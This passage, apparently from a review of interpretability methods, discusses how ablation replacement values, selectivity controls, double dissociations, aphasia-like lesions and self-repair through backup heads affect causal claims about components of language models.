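Yavuz shows how much the replacement value can matter even in a simple experiment. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The margin was the difference between the model's scores for the correct letter and the other one. Yavuz selected 12 neurons from layers 14 and 21: the six that lowered the margin most when set to zero, and the next six as ranked by a quicker estimate. Yavuz then measured the effect of each of the 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of these neurons at the last token of the prompt.

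By the usual standards the group did well:

- Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no measurable effect.
- The effect of each subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects (*R*² = 0.99), and no pair interacted noticeably.
- The ranking of subsets was nearly identical when Yavuz reworded the questions.
- On ten new questions, the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%, against about 1% in the other direction for random neurons.
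- One neuron in layer 14 was the strongest on all ten original questions, and it stayed the strongest when Yavuz swapped the two options.

When Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with the values they took on other capital-city questions, the margin barely moved. It changed by 0% when the other question had the same correct letter and by about 1% in the wrong direction when it had the other letter. Replacing the activations with their average over other questions also changed the margin by 0%. Without these tests, a researcher could easily have concluded that the neurons hold the model's knowledge of capitals.

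This is because μ is large and ε is tiny. The activations had a median size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average by only 0.12, so zeroing a neuron changed it about twenty times as much as swapping in another question's value. If the damage is roughly proportional to the change, the swap should reduce the margin by about 27% × 0.12 / 2.53, or 1.3%, and by less where increases and decreases cancel out.

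The model does depend on these neurons, which supports the modest claim that they matter here. But a signal that is nearly the same on every question can't carry the information that the answer is Paris. It can't directly favour the correct letter either, since that letter is A for some questions and B for others. Presumably later layers need the signal to work normally. This also explains why the effect transferred so well to new questions, which would ordinarily count in the group's favour.

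The random-neuron control could not have revealed any of this. It still sets activations to zero, only in different neurons, so it tests whether zeroing any 12 neurons would do as much damage. Yavuz chose these 12 because zeroing them did damage, so zeroing random neurons was almost certain to do less. A content-matched control keeps the same 12 neurons but replaces their activations with those from a comparable prompt. If the damage disappears, the neurons were not supplying anything specific to the original prompt.

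The content-matched control also has limits. Every replacement came from another capital-city question, so the neurons could still carry the information that the prompt asks about a capital city. The study covered only one model and 20 questions. The control doesn't always shrink the effect, since values from other questions did considerable damage in Yavuz's study of two-step questions. Without knowing Goodfire's replacement value, nobody outside the company can tell which of these cases the Lion King neurons resemble.

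### How much the conclusions move

How researchers corrupt a prompt can change the results of activation patching. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring activations from the original. One adds random noise to the vectors for the key words, and the other replaces those words, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Earlier work with noise had traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL to a band of MLP layers in the early middle of the network. Zhang and Nanda also found that the effect of restoring activations peaked in those layers when they used noise, but the peak was two to five times lower when they swapped the words.

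Adding noise also implicated different attention heads than swapping words did on the indirect-object task. With noise, a head that helps with the task appeared to harm it, probably because noise disrupts the early layers where that head works. Measuring the probability of the correct answer can also hide parts that work against it, since a probability already near zero has little room to fall. Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping words and measuring the difference between two logits.

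Miller and colleagues extended the point to tests of whole circuits. They listed six choices behind any such test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate parts or the connections between them
- the replacement value
- which tokens to ablate
- whether to destroy the signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

"Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust" compares seven well-known studies, no two of which made all the same methodological choices. It concludes that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. For example, when a circuit has to complete a sentence with the right name, mean ablation preserves the information about the sentence's grammar, so the circuit only has to choose the name, while under zero ablation it has to handle both.

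The largest measurement of this kind is Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would describe it in compatible ways. The study tested every combination of seven choices, 15,840 in all, on GPT-2 small performing the indirect-object task. The choices were the search objective, the replacement method, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed, and every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program turned each resulting circuit into a short statement, such as "early layers, distributed" or "late layers, sparse".

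Of these combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit. The flip rate is the probability that two of them, picked at random, give different statements:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n_c*(*n_c* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of combinations and *n_c* is the number that gave statement *c*. The result was 73.2%. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers (41.1% of combinations) and the next most common placed it in late layers (28.5%), so the two main answers contradict each other. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

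Fixing any one choice helped only a little:

| What all analysts hold fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Replacement method | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Circuit size, with size also dropped from the statement | 27.1% |

The last row suggests that the headline figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, much of which comes from comparing small circuits with very large ones. The combination of replacement method and corrupted prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variation in size. Among circuits of equal size, those found by the search were also more consistent than random ones, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3%. Still, analysts who agreed on the size and reported only the layers would contradict each other more than a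 quarter of the time, which is poor for a method meant to provide evidence. The study covers one small model and one task, and one of the four metrics supplied 52% of the surviving combinations instead of the planned 25%.

### When the choice matters

If a unit's average activation is close to zero, zero ablation and mean ablation are nearly the same operation and should give similar results. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on the 1% of neurons most responsive to grammatical errors. In five model families with average activations near zero, the performance drops under the two methods correlated at between 0.988 and 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma. In GPT-2, whose average activations are often well away from zero, it was 0.541. Many circuit studies use GPT-2, so their results may depend on which method they used.

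Different replacement values also often give similar results when researchers remove a few parts with large effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for grade-school maths problems. Replacing the heads with zeros lowered performance by 40.6 points, and replacing them with means lowered it by 36.3. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6.

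The clearest counter-evidence to the worry about replacement values comes from Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, who trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and identified the neurons and attention channels that contributed most to each predicted word. Oskin then ran two tests with three replacement values:

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the identified parts: how often the prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
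| Keep only those parts: how often the prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

When the parts are removed, the three replacement values give results within seven points of each other. Oskin's explanation is that a part that contributes heavily to one particular word stops doing so whatever value replaces it. This fits with Yavuz's result if the identified parts vary a lot between prompts, as one would expect of parts that promote a particular word. Yavuz's neurons, by contrast, hardly varied among capital-city questions.

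Keeping only the identified parts is a much more severe intervention, because it replaces almost everything else the model computes. Using zeros as the replacement here also makes the circuit look better than it is. In Oskin's model, the total push against the predicted word was typically twenty times the net push towards it. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes that opposing push, so the word's score can end up higher than in the intact model.

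*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar distortion in Llama models. Under zero ablation, a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" retained about 70% of the larger model's accuracy when run alone, yet removing those heads lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. Either the model had redundant heads or zeroing the other heads removed interference.

A keep-only result can still hold when the replacement value changes. Oskin also searched for the smallest set of parts that could reproduce a prediction on its own, and the objection to zeros applies fully to that search. To test the objection, Oskin replaced the zeros with an estimate of the routine signal that each layer passes on regardless of what the model is about to predict. The median set had 16 parts with zeros and 18 with the estimated signal. These medians exclude predictions that the replacement signal could produce with no parts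 kept, which made up a quarter of the total for the estimated signal.

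## Selective effects, controls and dissociations

An ablation that stops a model from doing arithmetic may also stop it from forming sentences, even if the replacement value is well chosen. Researchers check for this by testing the ablated model on other tasks. An effect is selective if the ablation damages one ability much more than others, and much more than matched control ablations do.

### Selectivity as a number

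Let *d*(*t*) be the damage to task *t*, meaning the intact model's accuracy minus the ablated model's, in percentage points. The selectivity of an ablation for a target task *T* is

*S* = *d*(*T*) − the largest *d*(*t*) among the other tasks

Suppose a researcher removes 50 neurons that seem to matter for arithmetic, and separately removes 50 random ones, with these invented results:

| Task | Intact model | Chosen neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
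|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 90% | 48% | 87% |
| Capital cities | 85% | 73% | 83% |
| Grammar | 95% | 92% | 94% |

Ablating the chosen neurons lowers scores by 42 points on arithmetic, 12 on capital cities and 3 on grammar, so *S* = 42 − 12 = 30. For the random neurons, *S* = 3 − 2 = 1.

Subtracting the largest other damage is stricter than subtracting the average, because a researcher could raise a score based on the average by adding easy, unrelated tasks. Adding a task can only lower *S* or leave it unchanged, so a score from a few tasks is an upper limit. If the researcher later tests counting and finds 40 points of damage, *S* falls to 2, which suggests that "arithmetic neurons" is the wrong name.

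The score also depends on how far each task can fall. Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, so a model that starts at 55% has only about 5 points to lose, and the task will look spared whatever the ablation does.

### What each control rules out

Goodfire and Yavuz both compared the neurons they studied with random ones, which rules out the possibility that the model is fragile to any intervention. This is the easiest control to pass, because researchers usually choose parts that are very active or whose removal did damage.

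A stricter control removes other parts that disturb the model equally. Researchers can measure the disturbance as the change in the final residual stream, or as the KL divergence, a standard measure of distance between two probability distributions, between the model's next-token predictions before and after. If equally disruptive parts hurt arithmetic just as much, the chosen neurons merely carried a large signal. (Content-matched replacement, as in Yavuz's experiment, addresses a separate worry, that the parts carry nothing specific to the prompt.)

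Neither control rules out an apparent selective effect that arises because the target task is harder. Suppose an ablation lowers the margin on every question by 1 logit, and the margins on each task follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On an easy task with an average margin of 3, accuracy falls from 99.9% to 97.7%. On a hard target task with an average margin of 1, it falls from 84.1% to 50%. The selectivity score is 32 points, higher than in the arithmetic example, although the ablation lowered every margin equally. Matching the tasks for difficulty removes this explanation, as does measuring the damage in logits, which here gives 1 for both tasks and a selectivity of zero.

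Researchers should also measure the damage on prompts they didn't use to choose which parts to ablate, because a search through thousands of neurons or heads can find a set that happens to ruin one particular answer but doesn't matter for the ability.

### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists faced the difficulty problem long before AI researchers did. If a patient fails task 1 and passes task 2, a pattern called a single dissociation, the two tasks may depend on different parts of the brain, or task 1 may just be harder. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued for a more demanding test, the double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task 1 but not task 2 and another impairs task 2 but not task 1. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both results. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes the usual conclusion as the "relative functional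 independence" of the two brain areas. In its example, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

To rule out a single quantity that drives both scores upwards, a double dissociation has to cross over, meaning that lesion A leaves the model better than lesion B does on one task and worse on the other. Suppose A leaves a model with 40% on task 1 and 60% on task 2, while B leaves it with 80% and 70%. The model does worse on task 1 than on task 2 after A, and the reverse after B. But B's scores are higher on both tasks, so B may just be the milder lesion, with accuracy on task 1 depending more steeply on how much of the network still works. If a single quantity drives both scores upwards, the lesion that leaves more of it can't be worse on either task, so a crossover would rule this explanation out. *Measuring unconscious cognition*,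 on perception without awareness, cites a formal proof of the same principle.

Real patients do show crossed patterns. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to one nerve tract, the left arcuate fasciculus. One named 95% of pictures correctly but repeated only 60% of words, while another named 28% and repeated every word. Across the group, however, the two abilities tended to decline together (correlation 0.73). All 30 patients had damage to the same tract, so the crossed pair alone doesn't show that naming and repetition depend on two separate places.

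### From dissociations to modules

Tim Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* made the best-known case that double dissociations reveal the mind's modules, components that each do one job largely independently. The main objection is that networks without such modules can also produce double dissociations.

The standard example comes from Plaut (1995), *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, who trained a small network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. For every word, the network used both feed-forward connections, which carry the signal from spelling towards meaning, and recurrent connections, which loop back and clean up the result. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they made better use of the clean-up connections and relied less on the feed-forward ones. Damaging the feed-forward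 connections therefore hurt abstract words more, and damaging the recurrent ones hurt concrete words more. By the usual reasoning, there would be one module for abstract words and another for concrete words, but the network had neither. Random damage to the same pathway could even produce either deficit, depending on which connections it hit.

*Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* makes a similar point about healthy people. Its model has no separate verbal and visual stores, only differences in the features that each task encodes, yet it fitted a double dissociation from memory experiments. The psychologist Nick Chater, responding to Shallice, argued that even a fully distributed system, which has no separable subsystems, can show double dissociations.

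John Dunn and Kim Kirsner argued in "What Can We Infer from Double Dissociations?" (2003) that a double dissociation doesn't imply separate functions. Two separate functions would produce a double dissociation if each task used only one of them and each lesion damaged only one. But to infer separate functions from a double dissociation, researchers have to assume that the tasks are pure and the damage selective, which is much of what they wanted to show.

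Defenders reply that neuropsychologists never needed a proof. They treat a double dissociation as ordinary evidence, which supports separate functions to the extent that they explain the dissociation better than rival accounts do. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* takes this approach to JB, a patient with a severe and selective short-term memory deficit. It argues that JB's case supports a separate system for holding speech sounds in mind, but allows that other abilities, such as understanding meaning, may not divide up this way.

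I think the defenders are right about the kind of inference, but this makes rival explanations matter more. Plaut's result correctly indicated that the two sets of connections contributed differently to the two kinds of words, but it would be a mistake to name each set after the words it affected most. In a later commentary, Chater concluded that researchers have to judge each deficit on its merits, together with other evidence. Chater's example is a single dissociation in which some patients read familiar words fairly well but struggle with made-up ones, which challenges certain network models of reading. A single dissociation that tests a definite theory can therefore be more informative than a double dissociation that doesn't test one.

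### Transistors for Donkey Kong

A test on a system we already understand shows how badly a selective effect can mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. The simulation reproduced all 3,510 transistors and could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

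Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 transistors that some games needed and others didn't. Some of these stopped only one game when removed, so the usual reasoning might lead someone to identify a Donkey Kong transistor and a Space Invaders transistor, and to treat the pair as a double dissociation.

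Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game. Removing a transistor can disable just one of the three games because only that game needs the transistor's operation to start, and a fourth game might need it too. The experiment had none of the flaws that the usual controls address. The lesions were exact, the simulation had no random variation, and the selectivity was as large as it could be, since one game failed and the others ran. The mistake was to describe the transistor's function in terms of the tasks the researchers happened to choose.

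"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, because a failure would then have indicated a problem with that operation. A language model is hard to test this way, because answering any question also requires it to read the prompt, keep track of grammar and produce a word.

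The analogy between the chip and a language model is limited. Nothing in the chip is specific to Donkey Kong, because the game is in software that the chip reads. A language model stores what it learns in the same weights that process text, so neurons specific to a topic could exist. The chip result is still a reason not to infer that they do from selective damage alone.

### Language-selective units

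Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied this method to language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 items long. They treated each number in the residual stream after a given layer as a unit, and selected the 1% of units that most reliably responded more strongly to sentences. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that is about 1,300 of 131,072 units.

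They then ablated these units in ten models. The intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". After the ablation they produced gibberish such as "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When the same number of random units were ablated instead, four of the five models in the published examples still completed the sentence correctly. Ablating just 0.125% of units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

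This is strong evidence that the units matter, but much weaker evidence that they matter selectively for language. They are selective in what activates them, responding more to sentences than to equations or computer code. To show a selective effect, a model without them would have to keep some other ability, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs did not. Without the units, a model can't understand its input, so it can't do any task that comes in words. The selectivity score would presumably be near zero for any pair of such tasks. An article from their university, EPFL, nevertheless quotes the team comparing the models to stroke patients who lose language "while everything else is intact", even though they write in the paper that this part of the comparison doesn't hold.

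Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offered another explanation for the damage. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even recording their values imprecisely severely harms a model. A method that looks for differences in activation may pick up these outliers, and setting them to zero would then wreck the model even if they had nothing to do with language. Random units are a poor control for this because they would probably include few of the rare outliers. The objection isn't conclusive, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units with a *t*-test, which divides the difference between conditions by its variability, so a unit doesn't rank higher merely because all its values are large. A more direct test would use control units whose removal disturbs the model's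 activations by the same amount.

Later results with the same kind of localiser were less dramatic. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* looked for units that respond to particular grammatical errors. Ablating them lowered performance on those phenomena by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. Losses were no larger for the phenomena whose units were most consistent across sets of sentences, so how reliably units responded was a poor guide to how much the model depended on them.

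The method worked less well for abilities other than language. AlKhamissi and colleagues had also looked for units for hard reasoning and for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, and found convincing ones in only a few models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated this search in 16 models of 3 to 90 billion parameters, using random units and the units least active during the localiser task as controls. Ablating the top 1% of units did no significantly greater damage than ablating the controls. On a mathematics benchmark, ablating the least active units did the most damage. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units for mathematics did more damage than ablating the units for theory of mind. A double dissociation would require the opposite, and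 this result was detectable only because the study localised units for both abilities.

Hanna and colleagues found circuits for ten tasks in each of five models. Half the tasks were about the form of language (such as subject–verb agreement) and half about its use (such as recalling a capital city). Each circuit had to recover at least 85% of the model's performance on its task. The typical overlap between two circuits, measured as shared connections divided by all the connections in either, was 0.15 for two form tasks and 0.11 for a form task and a use task, which hardly suggests a single language region. When run on other tasks, a circuit typically scored 0.11 to 0.14 on a task of its own kind and 0.01 to 0.05 on a task of the other kind, where 1 is the full model's performance. The separation between form and use circuits is therefore faint, and whether it shows up at all depends on the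 measure.

### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, speech is effortful and ungrammatical but comprehension is relatively good, while in Wernicke's aphasia, speech is fluent but makes little sense. If separate lesions in a language model reproduced the two conditions, they would show a double dissociation that clinicians have studied in patients for a century. Three studies from 2026 tested whether they do, and the studies differ mainly in how strict their tests were.

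Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared an ordinary "dense" version of a model with a mixture-of-experts version, in which each layer sends a token to 8 of 64 small sub-networks, or experts. They trained each version further on transcripts of patients with one of two types of aphasia, and ranked its components by how much they were involved in that training. They then replaced the weights of up to 2% of the components in the original model with random values (about 20 of 1,024 experts in the mixture-of-experts version). They scored the results from 0 to 100 on a text version of a clinical test, in which a score below 93.8 indicates aphasia.

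Targeted lesions lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size, and larger lesions lowered it further. Broca and Wernicke lesions had nearly the same effect in the dense model, but Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster in the mixture of experts. Individual answers were suggestive. When asked "How are you today?", the mixture of experts with a Broca lesion replied only "Yes", and the dense model with a Wernicke lesion replied "You are not an AI model."

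The scores don't establish that these deficits are clinically meaningful. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so almost any damage would produce a "diagnosis". A single overall score can show that one lesion is worse than another, but not that the two impair different abilities. Lesioning random experts is also a weak control, since the model may rarely use them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the routing of tokens to experts might partly explain why the damage looks localised. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Bridging Brains and Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), lesioned experts in the same model and recovered part of the lost ability by retraining the remaining ones. The lesioned experts were therefore not the only parts that could support that ability.

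Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, were much more careful about controls. In five models of about a billion parameters each, they set between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix at a time to zero. The 2,528 lesions produced 112,426 answers, which another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked for 21 symptoms from a clinical checklist. Lesions to attention and to MLPs caused at least one symptom about equally often, in 56.8% and 59.4% of answers, but the mix of symptoms differed, with MLP lesions leading more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic answers.

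The two symptom profiles differed only slightly overall, by 3.7 percentage points, though the distance was 8.1 at full severity. The difference persisted when Roll and colleagues matched lesions for answer length and number of symptoms. In two of the models, they also paired 96 MLP lesions with attention lesions that had changed the next-token predictions and the final residual stream by nearly the same amount. The profiles in these pairs still differed by a median of 27 points. That figure isn't comparable with the 3.7, because it comes from comparing individual lesions and so includes a good deal of chance variation, but it suggests that the size of the disturbance isn't the whole explanation.

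The resemblance to human aphasia largely disappeared under the same scrutiny. Repetitive loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' answers but only 10.9% of the patients' and controls' texts, while unclear meaning appeared in 14.4% of the models' answers and 45.2% of the human texts. A rule for recognising the classical syndromes matched 50 of 306 human texts and none of 255 from models. Roll and colleagues deny that the models have aphasia. They treat a lesion as a stress test, not a measurement of what a component normally does, and list separately the claim that each analysis supports. They also note that the evidence comes mostly from small models. In a 7-billion-parameter model, ablating a component in a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

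*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for lesions that would make a model imitate a chosen type of aphasia. It used a classifier trained to tell patients' speech from healthy speech and from "scrambles", nonsense that only a broken model produces. For each model, the search ranked attention heads by the effect of removing each one alone, removed more and more of them until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 0.5, then restored any that didn't need to be removed. Across 11 models, two storytelling tasks and three targets (any aphasia, Broca's and Wernicke's), the search succeeded in 54 of 66 settings, and human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers.

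If the study had stopped there, it would have looked like a double dissociation. Three further tests changed the picture:

- The Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, three times the overlap expected by chance. Heads whose removal made an answer more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like too, with a rank correlation of 0.93.
- On new prompts, the lesioned models showed the targeted type in only 1 of 184 answers. Their language was generally worse, but the specific syndrome appeared almost only in the answer that the search had used.
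- Subtracting a "Broca" or "Wernicke" direction from the damaged model's residual stream undid 53 of the 54 lesions, which sounds like a cure. But removing a random direction undid 50 or 51, and nearly all the "cured" answers were scrambles.

The paper acknowledges that the lesions damage language broadly but still concludes that they isolate language functions in discrete circuits. The second test makes this conclusion hard to accept.

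A different intervention in the same study did transfer to new prompts. The researchers subtracted the model's average activations on healthy speakers' transcripts from its average on patients' transcripts, then added the resulting direction to an intact model's residual stream. At least one expert labelled 44 of 76 Broca-steered answers as Broca-like, compared with 13 of 77 Wernicke-steered answers. At least one expert labelled 44 of 77 Wernicke-steered answers as Wernicke-like, compared with 9 of 76 Broca-steered answers. This is as good a double dissociation as any in this literature. Yet the two directions were very similar, with a median cosine between 0.79 and 0.90 in every model and task (1 means identical directions). As in Plaut's network, two interventions can have different effects while acting on largely the same thing.

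### What a well-controlled selective effect licenses

Suppose the replacement values for the 50 arithmetic neurons were sensible, ablating equally disruptive neurons damaged arithmetic less, the other tasks were as difficult as arithmetic, and the result held on new prompts. A researcher could then write that, in this model and under this ablation, the neurons contribute more to arithmetic than to any other task tested, and that general damage doesn't explain the difference. The researcher could also predict that ablating them will impair the model's answers to new arithmetic questions of the same kind, but mostly not its answers about capital cities.

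Finding a second set of neurons whose ablation harms the other tasks more than arithmetic would also justify the claim that no single quantity, such as the overall health of the network, accounts for both results. Calling the first set an "arithmetic module" would still require evidence about what the neurons compute, since they might supply something that arithmetic needs more than the other tasks do, just as Donkey Kong might be the only one of three games that depends on a particular transistor.

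## How networks compensate for a removed part

When researchers remove part of a network, the rest of the network may compensate within the same run, which they call self-repair. An ablation that does almost no damage therefore doesn't show that the removed part was unused, because that part may do most of a computation in every normal run.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small performs the indirect-object task. On sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model ranks the right name, here "Mary", above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56 logits.

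The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that one name, here "John", has appeared twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Three heads called name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. When all heads outside the circuit are ablated, the circuit keeps 87% of the margin.

Wang and colleagues found that removing all three name movers at once reduced the margin by only 5%, even though these heads had looked like the parts that produce the answer. They put 59% of their attention on the right name, and a test of their weights showed that they copy almost any name they attend to. The margin fell so little because other heads started copying the name after the removal. The eight strongest of these are known as backup name movers. Before the removal, four of them had behaved much like name movers,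 while the rest had attended to both names equally or to the wrong one.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment with one sentence template and zero ablation. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them along with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Testing only the name movers would have suggested that they hardly matter.

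### Self-repair beyond one task

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a part's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the part's own output adds to the answer's score, which they can calculate without removing anything. The total effect is how much the score changes when they ablate the part and let later layers respond. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since ablation also removes the part's input to later layers.

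McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 prompts that required factual recall, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the score of the model's top answer, reduced it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

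Wang and colleagues guessed that networks learn backups because of dropout. But Chinchilla also compensates for removed parts, and DeepMind trained it without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training might occasionally break parts by accident and so favour networks that still work when this happens.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They define self-repair as

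self-repair = (change in the answer's score) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 logits to the right answer and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Researchers found self-repair after removing many of the later heads in several model families, but it was generally partial. The amount varied greatly from token to token for the same head, and sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

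Some of this repair involves no other part taking over. Before computing logits, the network divides the final vector by a factor *S* proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the network divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. If *S*′ is the factor after the ablation, then

change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

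If the answer's original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling hides more than half of the 0.5 loss, though it cannot supply the missing information. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

They attribute more of the repair to a few neurons that counteract the head. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The compensating neurons change with the prompt, so a head has no fixed set of them. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

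Rushing and Nanda think circuit searches can still work despite this compensation. A few parts matter far more than the rest, so a search that underestimates their effects by a third will usually still find them. It may well misjudge parts near the threshold, and compensation can be complete on a narrow task, the kind researchers usually study.

The "iterative inference" hypothesis may explain backup heads. It holds that each layer improves the answer in the residual stream where it can. On this account, several heads can copy a name, but once the earliest one does, its output stops the later ones from copying it too. Two observations support this. Backup heads also copy names on ordinary text in an intact network, and they start copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers receive. But some basic kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem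 to have backups.

### Searching for backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* turns the indirect-object result into a general search. Co-ablation means removing a suspected backup together with the part it might replace. The researcher first supplies a primary set *S* of parts known to matter, here the three name movers. (This *S* has nothing to do with the scaling factor above.) Each remaining head *u* then gets the score

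score(*u*) = size of the effect of removing *u* after *S* is gone − size of the effect of removing *u* while *S* is intact

The size of an effect is the variance of the changes in the logits, weighted by the probabilities the model gave in its normal run and averaged over prompts. A head scores about zero if removing it has the same effect, including no effect at all, whether or not the name movers are present. A backup head scores high because removing it matters much more once the name movers are gone.

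Gong and colleagues prove that a network can contain a backup that ordinary measurements miss. Their example has a backup *b* and an irrelevant part *n*, both with activation 1 in the normal run. Let *q* be 1 when the primary set is working and 0 when it is not, and let *w* be the pattern of logits that favours the right answer. The output is

logits = base + [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*] × *w*

When *q* is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever *b* is, so removing *b* or changing it slightly has no effect. The same is true of *n*, which does not appear in the formula. The two parts also have the same activation. When *q* is 0, the bracket equals *b*, so the output depends on *b* but still not on *n*. Unlike the silent backup in the toy network, which had activation 0 until its partner failed, *b* cannot be identified as a backup even from its activation.

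The proof shows only that such networks can exist, and it covers only methods that examine one part at a time. Backups in real networks are easier to detect. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads tend to be active on the same prompts as the name movers, and ranking heads by this correlation in the intact network finds the backups nearly as well as the new score does.

Gong and colleagues tested the score by ranking the 141 heads outside the primary set and checking where the eight documented backups placed. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. The new score reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard attribution method on the intact network. Four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads. The AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 whether the replacement values were zeros, means, resampled values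 or random noise.

As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other heads instead of the name movers. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage their removal caused, the size of the change in the output and their depth in the network. Using these as the primary set gave an AUC of 0.40 ± 0.13, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, and not to a disturbance of the same size elsewhere in the network.

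The method gives only limited support for claims about necessity because the researcher must already know the primary set. It cannot reveal two parts that work at the same time when neither has been identified. The evidence for the method is also weaker beyond this one circuit. Gong and colleagues compared the score with an independent measure of repair in 12 further tests covering four kinds of mechanism. The score and the measure agreed in direction in 11 tests, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12.

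### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair is usually a constant opposition that ablation releases, rather than a backup that switches on when the main part fails.

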